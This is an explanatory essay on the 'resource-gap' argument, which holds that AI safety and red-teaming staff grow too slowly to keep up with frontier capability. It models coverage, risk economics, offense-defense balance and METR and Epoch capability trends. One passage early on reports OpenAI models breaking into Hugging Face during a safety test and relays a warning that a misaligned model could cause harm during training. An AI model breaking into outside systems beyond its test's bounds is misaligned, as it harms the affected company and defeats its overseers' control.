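# Can AI Safety Staffing Keep Up with AI Capability? The Resource-Gap Argument and Its Assumptions

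## What does the resource-gap argument claim?

The resource-gap argument is that the people and money devoted to AI safety grow too slowly for safety work to keep pace with AI capability. AI safety is the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. Red teams do much of the practical work, deliberately attacking a model to find its dangerous abilities and failures before others do. If the argument is right, red teams fall further behind with each generation of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

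Spelled out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The capability of frontier models grows exponentially.
2. Safety resources grow linearly.
3. The more capable a model is, the more safety work it takes to hold it to a given standard.
4. The output of each safety worker does not rise fast enough to make up the difference.
5. Safety work that nobody does leaves dangers that nobody has detected.
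6. Therefore red teams and other testers fall ever further behind.

The argument concludes that safety work falls behind, which here means that coverage, the share of the needed safety work that gets done, shrinks. This is a stronger claim than that the backlog grows. If the work needed rises from 100 units to 1,000 while the work done rises from 90 to 900, the backlog grows from 10 units to 100, but coverage stays at 90%.

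The slogan rests on premises 1 and 2, but they do not establish any danger by themselves. If testing a model took forty hours regardless of its capability, a team of fixed size could keep testing every new model properly even as capability kept doubling. Premise 3 rules out this case. Premise 4 rules out the case in which testers' tools improve as quickly as the models, so that each tester can do twice the work whenever the amount of work doubles.

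People also disagree about whether safety staffing has to keep up with capability itself. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from their adoption by people and firms, and describes the spread of AI in safety-critical areas as slow. If harm comes mainly through use, the risks that testers have to cover may grow more slowly than capability. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that a smart model with bad aims will do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer uses it. Slow adoption would do little to prevent that kind of harm. The same article reports an example in which OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

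### Linear growth, exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount, a, every year, so S(t) = S₀ + at. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year, so C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time, the number of years the quantity takes to double. The doubling time is constant under exponential growth, but under linear growth each doubling takes longer than the one before.

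The table compares a safety workforce that starts at 100 people and adds 100 a year with a quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Year | Safety staff | Staff growth in that year | Doubling quantity | Quantity per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 400 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 400 | 33% | 800 | 2.0 |
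| 5 | 600 | 20% | 3,200 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 10% | 102,400 | 93.1 |

After year 1, the workforce's linear growth looks the same as exponential growth, because a hundred hires have doubled it. By year 10, the same hundred hires increase the workforce by only 10%, and each person faces 93 times as much AI capability as at the start.

Exponential growth always overtakes linear growth eventually, which makes the argument's conclusion seem inevitable, but this can take a long time. If the quantity grew by 5% a year instead of doubling, it would not pass the staff column until year 94. So the contrast between linear and exponential growth is not enough to establish whether the overtaking will happen within anyone's planning horizon.

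### What counts as safety resources

Safety resources are the people, money, computing power and, increasingly, AI labour used to make AI systems safe and to show that they are safe. Most discussions use the number of people as a proxy for the total, because people are the easiest part to count. Even so, that number depends heavily on who is included.

McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. The technical list includes academic groups, start-ups that study the inner workings of models, and training programmes. The non-technical list includes policy institutes, the European AI Office and campaign groups such as Pause AI. Few of these people work mainly on attacking models. The "Evals" category, for organisations that specialise in testing, has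 three entries: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. The estimated workforce is therefore about 1,100 if the whole field is counted, or 100 if only specialist testers are.

The figures for the AI companies are less reliable. McAleese put 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and readers of the post objected that some of these looked too small. He explained that the numbers were intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. He had tried to count teams that work on safety full time, and he conceded that staff who sometimes work on safety could raise the effective total considerably.

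A testing organisation could double its staff and still complete less testing per model, because testing also depends on time, model access and money. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often share a single access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder cybersecurity test out of serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

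### What red teams and evaluators do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the simplest kind, in which testers give a model harmful or misleading requests and check whether it refuses, offers something safer or complies. Testing is harder when models use tools and remember long conversations, because a model may answer the first question properly and comply with a harmful request only after the user has gradually changed the context.

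Red-teaming is adversarial testing. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI developers took it from cybersecurity. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, with different strategies, until it does it. CSET distinguishes this from capability elicitation, which aims to find out what a system can do, and notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Both belong to the safety work in premise 3. But finding out whether a model can write a working cyberattack is a different task from finding every prompt that gets it to write one, so there is no reason to assume that the two kinds of work grow at the same rate.

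CSET also notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. The work therefore has no natural end, and the amount of "the needed safety work" is undefined until someone chooses a standard. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices. CSET's suggestions for better measurement included testing each model with and without its safeguards, and comparing how much a prompt has to change to defeat successive versions of the same model. Without measures like these, it is hard to claim that one system was red-teamed better than another, and the claim that red teams are falling behind requires that comparison over time.

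The companies that build the models do much of this testing themselves. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that an evaluator has to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests to that dependence. His explanation competes with the resource-gap argument. If Chan is right, some of the apparent shortage of testers is due to evaluators' weak bargaining power, which hiring more staff would not fix.

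### Where the reasoning comes from

The resource-gap argument descends from one that predates concern about AI. Lawyers and policy scholars call the older argument the pacing problem, the claim that technology moves faster than the rules that govern it. Larry Downes, a business writer and lawyer, gave the best-known statement of it in a 1998 book with Chunka Mui. Selby (2010) quotes it in *The Laws of Disruption*, a review of Downes's later book of the same name: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially." By 2009 Downes had replaced political systems with legal ones, and *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) reproduces that version. Selby traces the idea further back, to Joseph Schumpeter on creative destruction in 1942 and Thomas Kuhn on paradigm shifts in 1962. Downes opens with a railway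 case from the late 1800s, in which a lawyer for aggrieved shippers told the US Supreme Court that the old law did not fit the new kind of competition.

Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, published in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), is bleaker. Downes describes institutions as advancing slowly, but Marchant says legal oversight is slowing down, with legislation in gridlock and courts moving at a glacial pace. As a result, he says, obsolete rules govern some problems and others have no meaningful oversight. AI testing has similar gaps. Some tests have become so easy that their scores no longer separate current models, and some dangers have no test yet.

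The resource-gap argument changes the pacing problem by identifying a different bottleneck. Marchant's bottleneck is procedure, and hiring more staff would not help a gridlocked legislature pass laws faster. The bottleneck in premise 2 is the amount of labour and equipment available, which money can at least partly increase. In both cases, the mismatch alone does not determine whether more regulation is the right response. According to Selby, Downes distrusts regulation and would have government set a few online protections and otherwise leave the internet alone, while most people who now apply the same reasoning to AI want more oversight.

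Researchers and institutes have repeatedly made the AI version of the claim, usually in softer terms than the slogan. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular expert assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), he called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place a critical challenge. CSET wrote in 2025 that advances in evaluation methods had yet to match the pace of AI. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) presents frontier AI as exposing the limits of today's testing systems. All three describe a gap, but none depends on safety resources growing linearly. "Linear" is a stricter version of Downes's "incrementally", which implies small steps but no particular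 curve.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the worry furthest, arguing that AI able to substitute for human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It also considers which preparations can wait until then. In that scenario, testing is one of many human activities under strain, and a steady exponential may understate how fast AI capabilities grow.

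### Three versions of the claim

People who talk about a resource gap can mean any of three things, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

**Linear against exponential** is the version in the premises above. It is the easiest to refute, since it fails if safety resources grow by a steady percentage. McAleese's data already cast doubt on it. An exponential curve of about 21% a year fits his technical workforce best, though a straight line fits the non-technical one well.

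The **slow exponential against fast exponential** version of the argument still holds after that finding. If the staff of 100 in the table grew by 21% a year instead of by 100 people a year, it would reach 259 after five years rather than 600, and would not overtake the linear path until year 15. Both paths fall behind a quantity that doubles every year. Showing that safety staffing grows exponentially therefore does little to show that testers can keep up. The relevant comparison is between growth rates, after allowing for how much extra work each gain in capability creates and how much more each worker gets done.

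**A gap in absolute size** is the difference between the number of people working on safety and the number working on capability at a given time. If 1,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on capability, and both groups grow by 30% a year, the difference widens every year while the ratio stays at one to fifty. Whether one to fifty is too few depends on how much safety work there is to do, which the ratio doesn't measure. Commenters on McAleese's post disagreed about how to judge the size of the safety workforce. One compared it with employment in climate-related jobs to show how small it was. A reply cited the Human Genome Project, with some 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with some 2,000, as signs that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Those figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. A larger problem with the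 genome comparison is that the genome's length was fixed, while the amount of safety work may grow as AI capability advances.

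## What would have to be true for the gap to widen?

Whether a slowly growing safety workforce falls behind depends on how fast the work grows. A small model makes this exact, using four quantities:

- C is the capability of frontier models, on whatever scale one chooses.
- W is the amount of safety work it takes each year to hold those models to a fixed standard.
- R is the number of safety workers.
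- A is the output of each worker, in units of work per year.

The equation W = k × C^b relates work (W) to capability (C), where k is a constant and b is the workload exponent. At b = 0, the work never grows. At b = 1, it doubles whenever capability doubles, and at b = 0.5, capability has to quadruple before the work doubles. The exponent can also be above 1. For example, if testers had to check every pair of a model's abilities for dangerous combinations, doubling the number of abilities would roughly quadruple the work, which corresponds to b = 2.

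The workers complete A × R units a year, so:

coverage = (A × R) / W = (A × R) / (k × C^b)

Coverage rises with A and R and falls as C^b grows. In terms of growth rates, the growth rate of coverage equals the growth rate of A, plus the growth rate of R, minus b times the growth rate of C. Coverage therefore falls exactly when:

b × (growth rate of C) > (growth rate of A) + (growth rate of R)

These have to be continuous growth rates, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Ordinary percentages give wrong answers when growth is fast. For example, if capability multiplies by eight and b = 0.5, the work multiplies by the square root of eight, or 2.83, which is a rise of 183%. Halving capability's 700% rise would wrongly give 350%.

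The exponent b also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If every score is squared, capability's continuous growth rate doubles and b halves, but their product, the growth rate of the work, stays the same. So it is a mistake to combine an estimate of b from one measure of capability with a growth rate from another.

The model also holds k constant. If developers release more models each year and every one needs its own tests, k rises, and its growth rate goes on the left-hand side of the inequality.

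### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that capability grows eightfold a year, safety staff grow by 21% a year and output per worker stays constant. The 21% is McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical safety staff, and the eightfold growth is equivalent to doubling every four months. The next section examines both figures. The table gives coverage as a percentage of its starting level.

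| Workload exponent b | Work after 1 year | Coverage after 1 year | Coverage after 3 years | Yearly rise in output per worker that would keep coverage steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 121% | 177% | none |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 80% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 43% | 8% | 134% |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 15% | 0.3% | 561% |

The continuous growth rates are 0.19 for staff and 2.08 for capability, so the break-even exponent is 0.19 / 2.08, or about 0.09. At that exponent, capability would have to grow roughly two-thousandfold before the required safety work doubled. On these numbers, coverage falls unless safety work is almost independent of capability or output per worker rises quickly.

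The result is sensitive to the capability figure. If capability only doubled each year, the break-even exponent would be about 0.28. That condition is still demanding, but three times as lenient.

### What linear hiring adds

Staff grow exponentially in the example, but the resource-gap argument assumes linear growth. With linear hiring, the growth rate of R falls toward zero, so coverage eventually falls if b × (growth rate of C) exceeds the growth rate of A alone.

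The outcome then no longer depends on hiring. If b is zero, coverage keeps rising however fast capability grows. It also keeps rising if output per worker grows faster than the work. But if b is even slightly positive and output per worker stays constant, coverage must eventually fall.

If b is small, that can take decades. With b = 0.05 and capability growing eightfold a year, coverage for the workforce of 100 that adds 100 people a year rises for the first eight or nine years, to almost four times its starting level. It falls below its starting level only after about 34 years. At b = 0.5, coverage falls from the beginning. Using the resource-gap argument to make a claim about the next few years therefore requires an estimate of b.

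### Shared fixes, thresholds and serial work

In the model, safety work consists of identical units that any worker can do at any time. Real safety work differs in several ways, some of which help the testers.

A developer can fix a problem once for every copy of a model, however many people use it. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes it as the usual explanation for exponential economic growth, since everyone can use an idea at once and keep using it forever. The coverage model already allows for part of this, because W depends on how capable models are and not on how many people use them. It leaves out fixes that carry over from one model to the next. If a defence built for this year's model also works on next year's, testers only have to deal with new problems, and b is lower than the full list of problems would suggest.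 There is no such saving if every new model needs testing from scratch.

Some problems depend on reaching a threshold. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers go to the gap. The paper compares this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in the Second World War. For problems like this, coverage is a poor measure of safety, because nearly all of the benefit may come from covering the last 10%.

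Thresholds can also work in the testers' favour. Suppose a safety problem takes 500 person-years to solve, however capable models become. A workforce of 100 that adds 100 people a year would finish in a little over two years. Although the ratio of staff to capability would get worse the whole time, success would depend only on whether the workers finished before the first model that required the solution arrived.

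Other work is serial, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before. If a test needs four weeks of sequential experiments, adding testers can't shorten it to three. When a developer gives testers days with a model instead of weeks, as testers described to Axios, extra testers can make up only the work that can be done in parallel.

One way to represent this is to replace R with R^λ, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) does the same for research in general, because doubling the number of researchers may less than double their output. At λ = 0.5, twice as many people produce only 41% more. In the worked example, that would reduce the break-even exponent from about 0.09 to under 0.05.

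### Do the returns to research diminish?

Safety work includes research, and research may get harder as people solve the easy problems first. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across industries, products and firms, the paper finds that the number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. Its leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

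A pattern like that would be a serious problem for a workforce that grows linearly. A team of 100 that adds 100 people a year would be 18 times as large after 17 years. It would take another 306 years to grow 18-fold again.

Not everyone accepts the finding or how it was measured. "Research productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher, so ideas count as harder to find whenever a constant number of researchers fails to produce constant exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why that should be the benchmark. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures patents instead and finds that firms now get more of them per unit of research input. In its data, the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

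The patent measure is arguably the closer match for the coverage model. A × R counts pieces of completed work, such as flaws found or defences built, which are more like patents than like percentage growth. So Bloom and colleagues' result doesn't show that each safety worker will find fewer flaws every year. It is more relevant to whether A can keep growing at a steady percentage rate, as an exponentially growing workload would require.

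In Aschenbrenner's model, researchers find new ideas at a rate of S^λ × B^φ, where S is the number of researchers, B is the stock of existing ideas and φ (phi) is how much existing ideas help people find new ones. He assumes that φ is below 1. If S then grows linearly, the stock of ideas keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Human research alone would not make A grow fast enough for a linearly growing workforce to keep up with an exponentially growing workload. If φ were equal to 1, even a fixed number of researchers could keep the stock growing exponentially. Labour from AI systems could also change the answer, because it can grow without hiring.

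### When safety competes with a growing economy

Aschenbrenner built his model to answer a larger question, which is whether economic growth makes human extinction or a similar catastrophe more likely. Its mathematics is close to that of the coverage model. One part of the economy produces consumption goods, whose technologies create danger, and another part produces safety. The hazard rate, which is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time, is:

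hazard = constant × (consumption)^ε × (safety)^−β

Here ε (epsilon) is how strongly consumption raises the risk and β (beta) is how strongly safety lowers it. If β is 1 and capability replaces consumption, the formula is the reciprocal of the coverage formula.

Aschenbrenner first supposes that society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into safety. Consumption and safety then grow at the same rate, and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

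- If ε is less than β, the hazard falls exponentially toward zero.
- If they are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run because the same risk recurs every year.
- If ε is greater than β, the hazard grows without limit.

In the worked example, coverage falls to 43% in a year even though b is 0.5, which should be safe by this test because it is less than 1. Aschenbrenner's fixed share lets safety grow as fast as the source of the danger, but in the example safety staff grow by 21% while capability grows eightfold. If the output of safety work grew as fast as capability, coverage would rise at any b below 1. The resource-gap argument is essentially a claim that safety does not get a constant share of the growth.

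When ε is greater than β, a fixed share isn't enough, but Aschenbrenner finds that society can still survive by moving people into safety if two conditions hold. First, the proportional difference between ε and β, (ε − β)/β, must be smaller than a measure of how much extra output a growing population of researchers eventually yields, which he puts between 0.5 and 2. Second, people's desire for more consumption must fade fast enough as they get richer. They then increasingly value staying alive over buying more goods, and shift workers and scientists into safety quickly enough for the hazard to fall to zero. If the desire fades too slowly, people still move into safety, but the hazard levels off above zero and society has no chance of surviving in the long run.

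If ε exceeds β by more than that limit, the hazard keeps growing even with nearly everyone employed in safety. At the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, ε = 0.75 with any β below 0.5 would be enough for this to happen. He thought ε was likely greater than β, because the risk from technology seems to have risen over the past century even though people have put more effort into safety. He also said he could find no good data on safety spending, so this is an informed guess.

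In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced the model's safety sector with a society that decides at each moment how much potential consumption to give up for safety. They assume that safety effort has diminishing returns, and that society could lower the hazard by freezing its consumption and putting all its gains from new technology into safety. Under these assumptions, as in the earlier draft, the long-run chance of survival is above zero only if the desire for consumption fades fast enough.

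Under those conditions the hazard rises and then falls. At first people are so poor that giving up consumption for safety isn't worthwhile, so the hazard climbs along with technology. Later they can afford safety and buy more and more of it. In the paper's illustrative simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%.

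This is the best formal case that slow safety spending now need not mean disaster later, but the recovery depends on a planner who weighs the risks for everyone and can change course instantly. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of losing to a competitor can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society is. That objection seems especially strong for AI, where several companies and governments are racing. An economy that grows by 2% a year also leaves decades to change policy, but if capability grows eightfold a year, a one-year delay in hiring or training people matters a great deal.

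The form of the equation is also a choice, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that other formulas could replace Aschenbrenner's.

In the coverage model, slower technological growth is always safer if A and R are held fixed. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, stagnation is risky too, and that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Growth brings forward both technical solutions and the wealth that makes people willing to pay for safety. In the 2024 version, they also say that the effect of speed is ambiguous if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them.

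### When attackers and defenders both grow

The coverage model has no attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe study contests in which an attacker and a defender both increase their investment in the same proportion. In their models, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cybersecurity model shows why. A system contains a fixed number of flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers can use a flaw they find only if the defenders haven't found it, in which case it is called a zero day. The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attackers find multiplied by the share the defenders have missed.

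If a system has ten flaws and attackers and defenders each make enough effort to find one, the attackers can expect 0.9 zero days. That number rises to 2.5 when each side can find five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and to zero at ten. The attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but as effort increases, the defenders eventually find nearly everything and leave little for the attackers to use.

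Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

1. Where the defender fully covers a point of attack, attacks there fail.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker has a clear advantage at one point or more.
4. The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if any point gives way, and fails if they all hold.

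Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile. If a ship fires ten interceptors at ten incoming missiles, two missiles get through on average. With 100 on each side, 20 get through. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

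It is unclear which of these cases an AI model resembles. Patching a software flaw usually closes it, but a model trained to refuse one harmful request may still comply with a reworded version, which would violate the first condition. The second condition is also doubtful, because red-teaming cannot show that no weaknesses remain. If either condition fails, growth on both sides is not guaranteed to eventually favour the defenders.

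The resource-gap argument also concerns unequal growth, which their model can represent. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side starts with enough effort to find one a year. The attackers' effort then grows eightfold a year and the defenders' by 21%. By the third year, the attackers can find all 100 flaws, while the defenders can find fewer than two. More effort gains the attackers nothing after that, and in about 24 years the defenders can also find all 100 in a single year. They would catch up sooner if their earlier fixes lasted. Slow growth is therefore enough for the defenders to catch up when the list of flaws is fixed, but the system is exposed for about two decades first. The defenders never catch up if new models keep adding flaws faster than the defenders' effort grows.

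The zero-day model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about automated tools depends on a similar condition. They expect the tools to favour defenders decisively if they can find a large majority of a system's flaws faster than new ones arrive. They call the short-run effect ambiguous. More searching power helps attackers while searching power is still low, but automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders.

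More recent work does not settle whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software flaws may help both, and that many questions remain about how to tilt the balance towards safety. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts the value of asking which side the balance favours, since the aim is to shift it towards defence either way.

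*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that defenders will gain the later advantage only if companies invest in defence. If a hospital never runs the new bug-finding tools, criminals can still use them to break into its systems.

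## How fast are AI capability and safety resources growing?

The worked example above combined an eightfold yearly rise in capability, measured by the length of tasks AI models can complete, with a 21% yearly rise in safety staff, based on McAleese's count. Both figures are uncertain. The capability figure depends on which years and which scale one picks. The staffing figure depends on who counts as a safety worker and on guesses about how many there were in the past.

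### How quickly does the time horizon double?

The time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

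A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

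In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the horizon of the best models, each covering a different period. The last column gives the equivalent yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The eightfold figure is based on a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, which is within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure.

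Progress has been faster in recent years, but METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower starting points and higher end points make a steeper trend, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. (How much computing power testers let a model use also changes the trend, which the next section discusses.)

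The longest horizons are the least certain. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed human attempts at only five and relied on estimates for the rest. It measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

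METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

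AI capability is growing at a similar pace in cybersecurity, where many of the most immediate dangers lie. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that progress on its cyber tasks was above the earlier trend. It also calculated that METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, doubles every 4.2 months, or grows about 7.2 times a year.

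The disagreement over doubling times makes little difference to the resource-gap argument. The break-even workload exponent is about 0.09 in the worked example, 0.15 on METR's slowest trend and 0.07 on its fastest, so the condition for keeping up is strict on either trend.

### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

The same progress looks much less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a September 2026 update from Epoch gives 14. The chart has been close to a straight line since the pace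 changed in 2024.

The difference comes mostly from how each measure works. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results at once.

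If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The odds of a right answer are then 1 to 1, 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, so each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by 2.7. If C rises by the same amount every year, a plot of C is a straight line, but a plot of the odds is an exponential curve.

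METR's method has a similar structure. Its success curve uses the logarithm of the time tasks take humans, so each doubling of task length counts as an equal increase in difficulty. If the difficulty that models can handle rises at a steady rate, the horizon in minutes grows exponentially.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 have been scored on both measures. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by about 24 points, while the time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, or nearly six doublings. That is about four points per doubling. Two models are too few to establish a conversion rate, but they show how a steady rise in the index can correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

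The choice of scale also changes which advances look large. GPT-5's horizon was about 210 minutes longer than GPT-4's, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, added another 106 minutes. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was half as big as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when measured in minutes, but only a tenth as big when measured in doublings.

METR reports that an exponential fits its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. This is good evidence about task length in minutes, but it does not establish that capability itself grows exponentially, because nobody has shown that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable in any other sense.

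Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range in 2024 and early 2025, when the horizon rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore have occurred because tasks in that range differ little in difficulty.

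The size of the gap between two models on Epoch's index depends on the S-shaped curve in its equation, and other curves would fit the benchmark results about as well. The index also has no natural zero, so a rise from 150 to 165 points is not a 10% improvement, just as a rise from 10°C to 11°C does not make the air 10% hotter. The coverage model in the previous section multiplies and divides capability, so it cannot use the index directly.

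### Is progress speeding up?

Even a fixed doubling time may now understate capability growth. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

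If such an index and the horizon keep moving together, a steeper line on the index means that the horizon doubles faster. Its growth would then rise from eightfold a year to roughly fiftyfold. METR has not claimed this, and its finding covers only one company.

People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A trend line drawn from public releases may therefore understate how capable a company's internal models are. Hobbhahn is worried about those models, and warned that they could cause harm during training and internal tests. Anthropic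 redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders cannot judge how long the faster pace could last.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research. He says that in this data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

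OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

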